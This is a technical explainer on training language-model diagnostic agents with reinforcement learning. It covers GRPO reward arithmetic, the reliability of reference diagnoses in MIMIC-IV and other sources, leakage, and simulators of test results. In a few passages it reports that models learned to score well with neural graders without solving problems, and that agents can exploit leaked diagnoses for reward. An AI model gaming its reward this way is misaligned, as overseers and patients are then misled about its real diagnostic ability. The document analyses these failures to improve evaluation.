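# Training language-model diagnostic agents with reinforcement learning: reward design, matching to reference diagnoses, and evaluation

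## How a diagnostic agent works and how reinforcement learning trains it

A diagnostic agent is a language model that gathers evidence about a patient in steps, by questioning the patient, ordering tests, or searching medical records and literature, and then commits to a diagnosis. In reinforcement learning, the agent works through a case, a program scores the attempt, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is called the reward, and in diagnosis it mostly measures agreement with the diagnosis already on record for the case, known as the reference diagnosis or ground truth. Agreement with the record is only a proxy for being right about the patient, and diagnosing well involves more than being right. It is therefore an open question, for every system of this kind, whether an agent that earns more reward also diagnoses better.

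In a clinic, such an agent usually serves as clinical decision support, which is software that gives a health professional information or recommendations about a patient and leaves the decision to that professional. The clinician orders the scan, writes the prescription and is responsible for mistakes. In the US, decision support software that meets certain criteria is exempt from regulation as a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the rest, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) lists among the criteria that the recommendations go to a health professional who can review the basis for them and need not rely primarily on them. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the latest guidance, the FDA's *Clinical Decision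 Support Software* (2026), leaves time-critical uses at higher risk of counting as devices. Diagnosing chest pain in an emergency department seems a clear example of such a use. The rules for generative models are still changing, and in August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking how it should assess and monitor them. Ardic (2026), a short review of clinical agents, treats human oversight as a safeguard around the agent rather than one of its abilities, and finds relatively little prospective evaluation in routine practice. Training mostly ignores the clinician, since the reward is based on the agent's own answer.

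Reinforcement learning came to medicine before language models did. *ResidencyRL* (Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2026) traces it back to dialogue systems that learned which symptoms to ask about (such as Wei and colleagues, 2018) and to systems that learned treatment choices from past records. The best known of the treatment systems, the AI Clinician (Komorowski and colleagues, 2018), learned doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs from intensive-care data. These early systems used structured inputs and chose from a small set of actions. In 2024 the AgentClinic benchmark tested language models in simulated consultations by prompting them, without training them. From 2025 several groups began to train language models on multi-turn cases, mostly of twelve turns or fewer. In 2026 *ResidencyRL*, from Google, extended this to 60 messages and eight further actions, such as submitting a diagnosis.

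### One patient, one rollout

In an invented example, a 61-year-old man has severe chest pain that began two hours ago. The agent starts with a few lines of text giving his age, complaint and history of high blood pressure. From these it writes a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of diseases that could explain the findings so far. It ranks heart attack first, followed by a clot in the lungs, a tear in the wall of the aorta (aortic dissection) and acid reflux. The agent orders an electrocardiogram, which lacks the typical signs of a heart attack. This makes a heart attack less likely but doesn't rule it out. The agent then asks how the pain started, and the patient says he felt a sudden tearing pain between his shoulder blades. The agent moves dissection to the top of the list. It searches a collection of guidelines, finds a recommendation for a CT scan with contrast dye, and orders one.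 The report describes a tear in the ascending aorta, and the agent gives acute aortic dissection as its final diagnosis. One complete attempt like this, from first information to final diagnosis, is called a rollout.

Published rollouts look much the same. *Evolving Interactive Diagnostic Agents in a Virtual Clinical Environment* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) shows one in which the patient has abdominal pain that has moved to the lower right. The agent orders a blood count, which shows raised white cells, and then a CT scan, which confirms appendicitis.

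An agent that stopped after its first list would have answered "heart attack" for the man with chest pain, and a clinician who acted on that by giving blood thinners could have made the bleeding worse. Settling on a diagnosis before there is enough evidence is called premature closure, and the need to avoid it is much of what distinguishes this task from answering an exam question. The disease is present from the start, but the agent sees only what its own questions and tests reveal, so it has to choose what to find out and when to stop. Researchers call this a decision problem under partial observation. Liévin and colleagues build this difficulty into their simulated patients. One of them is a woman whose lips are swollen because she takes a drug called lisinopril. If the agent asks about medication in general, the simulator's instructions are to answer "a blood pressure pill", and to give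 the drug's name, which settles the case, only if the agent asks for the exact drug or its class.

Four terms from reinforcement learning describe all this:

- The state, in strict usage, is the full situation, hidden disease included. Qiu and colleagues use the word for what the agent has in hand, namely the opening description plus every test so far with its result, and that is the handier sense for following a rollout.
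- An action is whatever the agent can do next: ask, search, order a test, or give the final diagnosis.
- The policy is the agent's rule for choosing. For each state it gives every possible action a probability, and the agent draws from these, so two rollouts of one case can go differently.
- The reward is the number that training tries to raise, computed for each rollout.

### How GRPO learns from four rollouts

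A reward on its own is hard to learn from. A score of 0.6 might be excellent on an obscure case and poor on an easy one, so the algorithm needs something to compare it with. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second model, often as large as the agent, to predict the score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which does without the second model and compares several attempts at the same question with one another. On the chest-pain case, with four rollouts, it goes like this:

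1. The current agent runs the case four times. Two rollouts end in "aortic dissection" and two in "heart attack".
2. The scoring program compares each answer with the reference diagnosis and returns 1, 1, 0, 0.
3. The algorithm takes the average, 0.5, and the standard deviation (a measure of spread), also 0.5. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. The correct rollouts get (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 and the wrong ones get (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1.
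4. The algorithm changes the model's weights so that the text the agent wrote in the +1 rollouts becomes more probable and the text in the −1 rollouts less so. A cap on each update and a penalty for drifting from an earlier copy of the model keep the change small.

Then the next cases come up, and the slightly altered agent runs them in turn. The table gives the same arithmetic for other outcomes.

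| Rewards of four rollouts | Average | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | none |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |

When all four rewards are equal, every rollout's reward matches the average, so the agent learns nothing from the case, whether it was right four times or wrong four times. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove a more general result for right-or-wrong rewards in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. The update from a case is the standard deviation of its rewards multiplied by the contrast between the correct and incorrect rollouts, so the agent learns most from an even split. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) warns that dividing by the standard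 deviation inflates advantages on questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, and the lone success in the table gets +1.73. But that case as a whole still produces a slightly smaller update than an even split, because its rewards have a standard deviation of 0.43 rather than 0.5.

Unanimous groups, in which all rollouts succeed or all fail, are common. If the agent solves a case with probability p, a group of G rollouts is unanimous with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For a case that the agent solves one time in ten, this probability is 66% with four rollouts and 59% with five, the number Qiu and colleagues used. Bay and Yearick reported that 44% of groups were unanimous on a large set of mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. Larger groups are less likely to be unanimous. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 rollouts per question, which would lower the probability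 for the one-in-ten case to about 0.1%. But each rollout in diagnosis is a whole consultation with a simulated patient or laboratory, so running 64 per case takes a lot of computing.

This problem is worst for hard cases. *Navigate the Unknown* (2025) notes that on hard problems in general, most attempts score 0 and the group provides little training signal. This is one reason designers add partial credit. Suppose none of the four rollouts lists the dissection first, but two list it second. If second place earns 0.5, the rewards become 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, and the model can again learn from the differences within the group.

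The advantages in the last row of the table are identical to those in the first, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards. When no rollout is correct, GRPO therefore reinforces near misses as strongly as it would have reinforced correct answers. It would do the same with rewards of 0.02, 0.02, 0 and 0, where the difference might come only from wording. (A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division, so those advantages would be only 0.01 in size.) Partial credit gives GRPO more signal to learn from, but it also gives any flaw in the scoring more influence.

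The other common addition is a process reward, which rewards intermediate steps such as a useful search or test. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, and GRPO then gives everything the agent wrote in a rollout the same advantage. If one of the successful chest-pain rollouts also ordered a pointless liver panel, that order gets +1 as well. Over thousands of cases this partly cancels out, since failed rollouts also include pointless tests, but the agent learns slowly which steps matter. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version in which a second model scores every step, and the advantage for each piece of text is the sum of the normalized scores from that point on. Diagnostic systems often use a simpler method, adding a score for the choice of tests or searches to the score for the answer. This can also break a tie, for instance by scoring two of four correct rollouts higher because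 they ordered better tests.

The benefit of process rewards seems to vary. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports 13.7% higher accuracy from rewarding the search as well as the answer. Qiu and colleagues found that rewarding well-chosen tests raised diagnostic accuracy by 4.4 points with their largest model and by about one point with the other two.

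### Prompting and imitation as alternatives

A developer can build a diagnostic agent at lower cost by writing instructions for an existing model without training it further, or by using supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce recorded work-ups word by word. Fine-tuning teaches the agent what a good case record looks like, but gives it no practice with the consequences of its own choices, because the record holds only the tests that somebody ordered. If the agent departs from the recorded work-up, it faces a situation its training didn't cover. With reinforcement learning, the agent makes its own choices during training, including mistakes, and is scored on the results.

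Qiu and colleagues compared all three on 750 hospital cases, with a simulator supplying the test results.

| Base model | Prompted only | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16.9% | 45.3% | 61.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 25.6% | 47.1% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 34.9% | 47.6% | 62.7% |

The figures are diagnostic accuracy. The smallest prompted model averaged about two turns per case before it answered, which is premature closure. The fine-tuned versions took nearly eight turns, and the reinforcement-learning versions stopped somewhat earlier and were right more often. The reinforcement-learning runs began with a short round of imitation on 1,000 hand-picked cases to teach the output format. After that round alone, the 14B model scored 35.5%, so nearly all of its gain came later. The simulator used in the test had also been used to train the reinforcement-learning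 agents but not the fine-tuned ones, so some of the gap may be due to familiarity with it.

These are small models, and a strong base model leaves less room for improvement. Liévin and colleagues started from Gemini 3.5 Flash, and on ordinary telehealth cases the share of good diagnoses rose only from 86.4% to 88.4%, well within the uncertainty. The thoroughness of history-taking improved much more, from 0.40 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also tried to get the same effect by putting five complete example consultations in the untrained model's prompt. Examples from the model's own best early attempts made it worse on every measure. Examples from the trained agent's best rollouts raised history-taking to 0.52 but did not improve diagnosis, and they produced the longest conversations of all. The same grader supplied the training reward and scored these comparisons, which favours the trained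 agent.

### Checking a number and checking a disease name

GRPO became well known for its use in mathematics, where the reward is easy to trust. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek-AI had its model put each final answer in a box, and a rule compared that answer with the known solution. For programming tasks, DeepSeek-AI ran the code against test cases. Researchers call these rewards verifiable because a fixed procedure determines whether the answer is correct. DeepSeek-AI avoided using neural networks as graders for reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn, during large-scale training, to score well with such graders without solving the problem.

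Diagnoses are hard to grade by matching text. If the reference diagnosis for the man with chest pain is "acute aortic dissection", an agent might answer "dissecting aneurysm of the aorta", an older name for the same disease, or "type A dissection", which is more specific and more useful to a surgeon. It might also answer "acute aortic syndrome", which is true but somewhat vague because it includes related conditions, or "aortic aneurysm", which is worded similarly but is a different disease. A rule that requires identical text would give all four answers a 0. Writing a more lenient rule requires a medical judgement about which differences matter.

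Qiu and colleagues use another language model to decide whether the two names mean the same diagnosis. This is reasonable, but it brings back the kind of grader that DeepSeek-AI had avoided. Even a perfect match is weaker evidence of a correct answer than it is in mathematics, because the reference diagnosis is what a clinician concluded at the time, or what someone later extracted from the chart, and it could be wrong.

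## Where the reference diagnosis comes from and how often it is wrong

The reliability of a reference diagnosis depends on who recorded it and why. Developers mostly reuse diagnoses that were recorded for purposes other than training a model. For example, Zheng and colleagues drew the cases for Deep-DxSearch, their literature-searching agent, from four kinds of source.

| Source | Who recorded the diagnosis, and why | Who is missing |
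|---|---|---|
| Hospital records (MIMIC-IV) | Treating doctors, to sum up the stay; then hospital coders, for billing | Children, and anyone who never went to hospital |
| Published case reports (PMC-Patients, RareArena) | Doctors, to publish an instructive case | Patients with ordinary illnesses, and those whose illness nobody explained |
| Online consultations (MedDialog) | Doctors, to answer a patient's written question | Patients whose problem needed an examination or a test |
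| Rare-disease collections (RareBench, Xinhua Hospital) | Mostly specialists, to document a known rare disease | People with a rare disease and no diagnosis yet |

Case reports probably have the best-argued diagnoses, since their writers had to persuade a journal, but the patients are unusual. Online consultations look weakest, because the doctor normally can't examine the patient and the transcript seldom shows whether the diagnosis was right. One of the test sets, Mendeley, is a table linking 85 common diseases with 172 symptoms and isn't based on individual patients, so a high score on it means that the agent's diagnoses match the table.

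### Doctors' diagnoses and billing codes

MIMIC-IV matters most here because it supplied about 40% of the Deep-DxSearch cases and all the training cases for DiagAgent, Qiu and colleagues' test-ordering agent. It contains records from one Boston hospital for adults who were treated in the emergency department or intensive care between 2008 and 2019 (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*).

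Each hospital stay can have two kinds of diagnosis. The doctor writes one under the heading "discharge diagnosis" in the summary of the stay. Trained staff then read the signed notes and assign codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) for billing. A stay can have up to 39 codes, listed roughly in order of importance, but billing rules affect the order. According to MIMIC's documentation for the *diagnoses_icd* table, which holds the codes, a patient with sepsis must have the infectious agent as the first code and sepsis as the second. A program that took the first code as the diagnosis would record the infectious agent instead of sepsis. Johnson and colleagues advise caution in using the order for research, since the billing department has little incentive to get it right.

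Coders also work from the full chart, while the agent sees only the part in the public release, so many codes have no support in the available text (*From Documents to Spans*, 2026). *MedicalBench* (2026) collects examples of this, keeping codes that two language models both judged unrelated to the discharge summary. An agent trained on such a label can't work out the answer from the evidence and can at most learn which codes are common. Codes are still used as labels, for example in the benchmark *SUP-MIMIC* (August 2026). Qiu and colleagues avoid the billing problem by using the doctor's discharge diagnosis.

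### How Deep-DxSearch turns records into cases

Zheng and colleagues process most of their sources in five steps:

1. They sort cases into common and rare diseases, using the Orphanet catalogue of rare diseases.
2. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, reads each case and rejects those with garbled text, too little history, or a diagnosis that contradicts or precedes the symptoms.
3. GPT-4o extracts the confirmed diagnosis and the symptoms, and checks both against the source text. A case qualifies only if the diagnosis is a definite disease rather than a vague label or a symptom, and if no listed symptom merely restates it.
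4. BioLORD, a model that measures how close medical terms are in meaning, maps common diseases to ICD codes, rare diseases to Orphanet codes and symptoms to a standard vocabulary.
5. Three physicians review a random sample of 150 cases. Zheng and colleagues say they extended the manual check to the whole test set, but most training cases had no such review.

The two rounds of selection remove nearly everything.

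| Source | Records at the start | Left after filtering | Used for training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV, common diseases | 318,976 | 52,078 | 7,257 |
| MIMIC-IV, rare diseases | 12,818 | 9,395 | 2,184 |
| PMC-Patients, common diseases | 250,294 (all diseases) | 56,054 | 6,421 |
| MedDialog, common diseases | 257,454 (all diseases) | 9,620 | 3,206 |

(Most of the cases that passed the filter but failed the stricter test in step 3 went into the database that the agent searches, which is another possible route for leakage.)

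In MIMIC-IV, GPT-4o rejected 84% of the common-disease records and only 27% of the rare ones. Rare diseases rose from 4% of the records to 23% of the resulting cases. A typical reason for rejection was the lack of a clear causal link between the patient's presentation and the final diagnosis. Rejecting such cases makes the labels cleaner, but it also removes many of the patients whom doctors find hard to diagnose. Accuracy measured on the remaining cases therefore applies to patients whose records GPT-4o judged coherent when given the diagnosis, and it would probably be lower across all the hospital's patients.

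### The 150-case check

The physicians found the right disease label in 148 of the 150 cases and counted 143 cases as free of extraction errors. That count must allow some small errors, because it includes all 25 rare-disease cases from MIMIC-IV, although 15 of the 269 symptoms that GPT-4o extracted from them were wrong. The disease codes were less accurate, with 84% to 88% correct for ICD and 81% to 90% for Orphanet. Wrong codes do limited damage in Deep-DxSearch because the score for the final answer compares disease names. A developer who scored answers by code would have a wrong target in one or two cases out of ten.

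The sample had no online consultations, probably the source that most needs checking. The check tested whether GPT-4o had copied the record faithfully, so a wrong diagnosis in the record would count as right if GPT-4o copied it correctly.

The physicians also checked for leakage, meaning clues in the case text that reveal the diagnosis. They found it in three of the 25 rare-disease cases from MIMIC-IV and two of the other 125 cases. With only 25 rare-disease cases, the true rate for that group could be from about 4% to 30%. Hospital records are prone to leakage because doctors write discharge summaries after they know the diagnosis, and because many patients with a rare disease have known about it for years. An agent trained on leaky cases can earn its reward by finding the disease name in the patient's history, without learning which test to order.

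Qiu and colleagues handle the same problem by using DeepSeek-V3, another language model, to remove every case whose discharge diagnosis already appears in the history. They filter again after the model rewrites the patient's opening description, because the rewriting can introduce the diagnosis. These filters seem sensible, but they also exclude patients whom hospitals see every day, such as a man with known heart failure who returns with a flare-up.

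Cruder leaks are common in published work. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 92 studies that used MIMIC to predict outcomes of a hospital stay, and found that 37 of them gave the model diagnosis codes from the same stay, which don't exist until after discharge.

### The 216 missed cases

Zheng and colleagues also asked three outside physicians to explain 216 cases, half of them common diseases and half rare, in which the agent's top five diagnoses did not include the reference diagnosis. One of the twelve reasons the physicians could choose was that the reference diagnosis was itself debatable. On average they gave this reason for 40 of the 108 common-disease failures and about 15 of the 108 rare ones. They blamed the agent more often for rare diseases, citing premature closure in 31 cases (versus 24 for common diseases) and a failure to tell competing diseases apart in about 19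 (versus 12).

So more than a third of the apparent errors on common diseases may not be errors. Deep-DxSearch left the reference diagnosis out of its top five in 42% to 58% of common-disease test cases, depending on the source. If the 108 failures are typical, the agent disagreed with a reference that physicians found debatable in roughly 15% to 22% of all common-disease cases. This is consistent with 148 of the 150 labels being correct, because a label can match the record exactly even when the record is open to dispute. The physicians knew they were explaining failures, which may have made them more likely to doubt the references. But the analysis also leaves out doubtful references that the agent matched.

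The gap between common and rare diseases makes some sense. A genetic test or a biopsy often confirms a rare disease, and someone who publishes a case report has usually established the diagnosis before publishing. A common diagnosis such as pneumonia may rest on a cough, a fever and an unclear X-ray.

### How often hospitals get it wrong

The evidence on wrong discharge diagnoses is also clearest for pneumonia. *Inappropriate Diagnosis of Pneumonia Among Hospitalized Adults* reports that 12.0% of 17,290 adults treated for pneumonia in 48 Michigan hospitals had an inappropriate diagnosis, and notes that many such patients still have the diagnosis when they leave hospital. A smaller study, described in *The role of empiric atypical antibiotic coverage in non-severe community-acquired pneumonia*, found that 44 of 259 patients treated for pneumonia (17%) had no infection.

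Figures for hospital patients in general are harder to interpret. Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, reviewed the records of 347 patients in Swiss hospitals and found a diagnostic error in 52 of them (15%). But they counted any missed chance of a correct and timely diagnosis, and their published examples are all delays that ended with the right answer, so the share of patients with a wrong final diagnosis must be lower than 15%. The two reviewers disagreed about 48 patients and independently agreed on only 18 errors. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.43.

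A diagnosis from later in the stay is still a better label than an early one. In *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis*, Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues (2026) followed 515 patients from a Swiss emergency department to a ward and found that the emergency and discharge diagnoses differed in 10.1% of them. They used the discharge diagnosis as their reference because the ward has more time, more tests and a chance to see whether treatment works, but they say it isn't a validated gold standard.

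Autopsies can show which diagnoses doctors missed, but only in patients who died. *Discrepancies between clinical diagnosis and hospital autopsy* reports no discrepancy in 73.9% of 1,112 cases, so about a quarter had one. Many discrepancies are minor. Among the intensive-care patients in *Comparison of antemortem clinical diagnosis and post-mortem findings*, the overall discrepancy rate was 23.1%, and 10.1% concerned the cause of death. Only 2.3% were in the most serious class, which *The medical autopsy as quality assurance tool in clinical medicine* defines as a missed major diagnosis that would have changed management and might have affected survival.

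Billing codes add more errors. Azzeri, Wan Musaludin and colleagues (2026), in *Factors Affecting the Accuracy of Clinical Coding in the Casemix System*, had experts recode 445 stays at a Malaysian teaching hospital without seeing the original codes. The hospital's code for the principal diagnosis was right in 76.4% of stays, but in only about 40% when the discharge summary didn't state a diagnosis clearly. They cite a systematic review of coding studies that found a median accuracy of 83.2%. Sandhu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing terminology mappings to ICD-10 coded data in Discharge Abstract Database*, linked 498,834 hospital records in Alberta. The clinicians' problem list and the coded discharge data agreed on 43.4% of codes, even at the coarse three-digit level. The two lists serve different purposes, which probably explains some of the disagreement.

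It seems plausible that roughly one hospital record in ten has a seriously wrong main diagnosis and that diagnosis codes are wrong more often, but this evidence doesn't establish a single error rate.

### What an agent learns from a wrong label

Suppose the hospital had recorded "muscle strain" for the man with the torn aorta and sent him home, and training used that diagnosis as the reference. If three of four rollouts answer "aortic dissection" and one answers "muscle strain", the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1. GRPO then gives the mistaken rollout an advantage of +1.73 and makes the three correct ones less likely. If all four answer "aortic dissection", every reward is 0 and the case has no effect. A wrong label therefore does most of its harm on cases where the agent's rollouts disagree.

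Random errors in the reference diagnoses would largely cancel out over thousands of cases and mainly slow training, but real errors follow patterns. In the Michigan hospitals, the patients at highest risk of a mistaken pneumonia diagnosis were older people, those with dementia and those who arrived confused. An agent trained on these records would be rewarded for mistaking confusion in an older patient for pneumonia. Test cases from the same hospitals would have the same bias, so this mistake would also raise the agent's measured accuracy.

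Deep-DxSearch includes only cases whose reference diagnosis is a definite disease, so its agent never earns a full reward for concluding that the cause is still unknown, even though that would be the right conclusion for some patients.

### Cutting several diagnoses to one

Many patients have more than one condition. When a discharge diagnosis lists several, Qiu and colleagues have DeepSeek-V3 build the case around a single primary one and keep the tests relevant to it. This simplifies scoring but drops the other conditions from the reference diagnosis. For example, a woman may be short of breath because she has both pneumonia and heart failure. If DeepSeek-V3 picks pneumonia as primary, an agent that answers "heart failure" scores 0, although that finding is true and important. An agent that finds the pneumonia and stops gets the full diagnosis reward, even though a doctor would call this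 premature closure.

It is also unclear which condition should be primary. For the reasons above, the order of the billing codes is not a reliable guide, so the choice depends on the language model's judgement. Physicians reviewed Qiu and colleagues' test cases for plausibility, but a case can be plausible even when its diagnosis is incomplete.

Keeping only one reference diagnosis per patient discards the most information for patients with several conditions, who are also more likely to have a diagnostic error. In the study by Marx and colleagues, about half the patients had three or more active conditions, and 20.9% of these patients had a diagnostic error, compared with 8.8% of the others. *SUP-MIMIC* keeps every coded diagnosis and asks the model about one candidate at a time, although its labels are still billing codes. Deep-DxSearch may name up to five diseases, but it has only one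 reference diagnosis to match.

### A checklist for accepting a case

*Taking a closer look*, a trial of an urgent care app, used a stronger reference diagnosis, made by a panel of three experienced general practitioners who had not treated the patients. Two of them first diagnosed each case independently from the history and findings, without seeing the original diagnosis or treatment. Where possible, they also had the patient's answers to a survey two to three weeks after the visit. This would be far too expensive for 100,000 training cases, but it is feasible for a test set and a sample of the training data.

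A case is fit for use if it meets these conditions:

- **Confirmation.** A test that can settle the question supports the diagnosis, such as a biopsy, a culture or a scan. Failing that, follow-up shows that the illness took the expected course and that no other diagnosis replaced this one.
- **Independent agreement.** Two physicians who can't see the recorded diagnosis reach the same one from the evidence, and a third settles disagreements. If they still disagree, the case has several acceptable answers or goes out.
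- **Origin.** The label comes from the clinician's final written diagnosis. The billing code is only a cross-check.
- **Available evidence.** The findings that support the diagnosis are in the text or in a test that the agent can order.
- **No leakage.** The opening text omits the diagnosis, its synonyms, treatments that reveal it, and anything dated later than the moment at which the agent starts.
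- **All active conditions.** The reference lists each of them and marks the one that explains the visit.
- **A record of rejections.** The developer counts the cases that each filter removes, by disease and type of patient.

Requiring confirmation also biases a dataset toward diseases that have a decisive test. No blood test or scan proves that a patient has migraine, for example, so a dataset limited to cases confirmed that way would contain no migraine. For such diseases, the reference diagnosis has to be based on follow-up and agreement between physicians.

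## Simulating patients and test results during training

A patient's record holds results only for the tests that clinicians ordered. The MIMIC-IV patients whom Qiu and colleagues used for training had an average of 29 tests each, nearly all of them laboratory tests. But an agent in training may order any test, and it needs a result before it can continue. Suppose the record of the man with chest pain contains the CT scan that showed his torn aorta, but no ultrasound of his heart. The ultrasound might also have shown the tear, so it would be reasonable for the agent to order one, but there would be no recorded result to return.

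When the agent orders a test that the patient never had, *MedAction* (Hsu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) returns the word "unavailable". Qiu and colleagues trained a second model, DiagGym, to write a plausible result. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Hua, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator called RAGES, which combines recorded results with a table of known links between diseases and tests. *MedExAgent* (Gao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) mostly treats the missing result as normal.

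| System | Reply if the test is in the record | Reply if nobody did the test |
|---|---|---|
| MedAction | Recorded result | "Unavailable" |
| MedExAgent | Recorded result | "No significant findings", or "not available" if the test isn't on the case's menu |
| DiagGym | Simulated result | Simulated result |
| RAGES | Recorded result | Result inferred from the table or by a language model, or sometimes none |

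### Refusing a test or calling it normal

MedAction's cases come from 2,896 published case reports. A language model extracts the opening information and every documented test with its result. The agent can obtain only those results, so it doesn't learn from invented findings. But case reports contain only some of the tests a sensible doctor might order, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge. If a report includes a CT scan but no heart ultrasound, an agent that orders the ultrasound gets nothing, while one that orders the CT scan gets the answer and probably the reward. Over many cases, this teaches the agent to guess which tests the original doctors chose, even where another test would have done as well.

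However, some refusals seem useful. Hsu and colleagues had a language model reconstruct an ideal work-up from each case report, in which every test returned an informative result. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate these work-ups. It did no better than the untrained model with good instructions, and it got stuck when a case departed from the ideal path. Imitation worked better when the examples came from other models that had worked through the cases themselves and encountered unavailable tests and inconclusive results. Most of this work used imitation, although Hsu and colleagues later applied GRPO in the same environments.

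For each case, MedExAgent gives the agent a list of available tests, made up of the recorded tests and some randomly chosen extras. The extra tests return "No significant findings". For a man with a torn aorta, that is a reasonable guess for a thyroid test but a bad one for a heart ultrasound, where it would give the agent false evidence against the right diagnosis. The list may also contain clues to the diagnosis, since the relevant tests could stand out among random ones.

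### How DiagGym writes a result

DiagGym is a 7-billion-parameter language model (Qwen2.5-7B) that Qiu and colleagues trained on 114,239 MIMIC-IV records covering 4,897 diseases. For each test in a record, the model receives the patient's history, the final diagnosis, all earlier tests and their results, and the name of the test. It learns to predict the recorded result word by word, treating numbers as text. During a rollout, the agent names a test and DiagGym generates the result, even if the record contains a real one. The agent receives the history and the generated results but not the diagnosis.

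Speed matters because DiagAgent's training used more than 100,000 rollouts, each with several tests. DiagGym takes about half a second per result on one GPU. DeepSeek-v3, a general model that can do the same job when prompted, needs sixteen GPUs and about 120 times as much computing.

Qiu and colleagues compared DiagGym with prompted models on 863 held-out cases, each with a different disease. Three physicians with over ten years' experience rated a random sample of 100.

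| Simulator | Consistent chains, judged by GPT-4o | Consistent chains, majority of physicians | Similarity to the real result, physicians (0 to 5) | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiagGym | 96.90% | 95% | 4.49 | 0.128 |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 88.81% | 54% | 4.09 | 1.336 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 92.40% | 44% | 3.97 | 1.839 |
| MedGemma-27B | 89.87% | 74% | 3.89 | 16.936 |

A chain is the whole series of results for one case, with the simulator building on its own earlier results, as in a rollout. A chain counts as consistent if its results don't contradict one another or the patient's history, even if they differ from what really happened.

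GPT-4o and the physicians agreed about DiagGym's consistency but not about that of the prompted models. GPT-4o rated Qwen2.5-72B the most consistent of the three, while the physicians rated it the least. GPT-4o's score of 96.90% for DiagGym would therefore be weak evidence by itself, but the physicians' 95% supports it. The gap between models was smaller for single results. Two of the physicians scored DeepSeek-v3 almost as high as DiagGym for similarity (4.66 against 4.71, and 4.49 against 4.70), while the third scored it clearly lower (3.11 against 4.05). DiagGym's main strength seems to be that its results are consistent with one another.

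The Wasserstein distance between the simulated and real values for a test is the average distance that the simulated values would have to move to reproduce the real distribution. If three patients have white cell counts of 6, 8 and 10 and the simulator gives 7, 9 and 11, every value has to move by 1, so the distance is 1. Qiu and colleagues first rescale the values by a mean and a standard deviation, which lets them average over tests with different units. DiagGym's distance of 0.128 then means that its simulated values are off by very roughly an eighth of a standard deviation. This reading is rough because the formula uses one mean and standard deviation for the simulated values and another for the real ones. DeepSeek-v3's distance is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.39 to 3.02, but even the lower end is three times DiagGym's.

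This comparison covers only 24 common laboratory values, and a similar one for written reports covers five types of imaging. Neither includes the rarer tests that often decide a difficult diagnosis. Qiu and colleagues also measured these distributions with no earlier test results in the simulator's input, because too much context could make its output nearly deterministic. In a rollout, the input for every test after the first includes earlier results, so later results may vary less than they did in the published measurements.

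### How RAGES combines a record with a table

Hua and colleagues work on pathology, where the agent starts from the patient's history and a description of tissue under the microscope. It then asks for markers, which are mostly antibody stains that show whether cells carry a particular protein. RAGES produces the results in four steps:

1. It looks for each requested test in the case report and copies any recorded result.
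2. It searches its table for the disease closest in meaning to the final diagnosis and retrieves the usual results for that disease. The table has more than 24,000 entries linking 1,629 diseases with 465 markers, and each entry gives a probability.
3. A language model, DeepSeek-R1, receives the final diagnosis with this material and infers the remaining results, using its own knowledge where the table has no entry.
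4. Each result gets a confidence level, which is 1 if it comes from the record, 0.8 from the table and 0.6 from the model's own knowledge. RAGES drops some low-confidence results at random to imitate failed tests.

The table has about 15 markers per disease, and only 287 of the 959 training cases included real test results in their records, so the language model often has to fill in missing results.

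With both the record and the table, 84.8% of the results were correct. The language model alone reached 80.2%, compared with 82.0% when only the record was added and 81.8% when only the table was added, so most of the accuracy comes from the language model. A result counted as correct if another language model judged it reasonable for the known diagnosis. Typical results pass this check, but a real, unusual result might fail.

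Hua and colleagues used RAGES to prepare results in advance. Unlike DiagGym, it has not yet been used to respond to an agent's requests live during reinforcement learning.

### When the simulator has the diagnosis

DiagGym and RAGES both receive the diagnosis that the agent is trying to find. Without it, a simulator could easily produce a normal CT scan for a patient with an aortic dissection, a tear in the aorta's inner wall. But giving the simulator the diagnosis may also make the results too typical. Some real patients with a dissection have a normal chest X-ray. If the simulated X-ray nearly always shows a widened shadow around the aorta, the agent learns to rule out dissection whenever the X-ray is normal, which could be fatal for a real patient.

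DiagGym's laboratory values vary slightly less than real ones (a normalized variance of 4.65 against 5.31), but the difference is far smaller than the uncertainty. The bigger problem is that the evaluation has only one case per disease, so it can show that white cell counts vary realistically across 863 diseases, but not whether they vary realistically among patients with the same disease, which is the variation that makes diagnosis hard.

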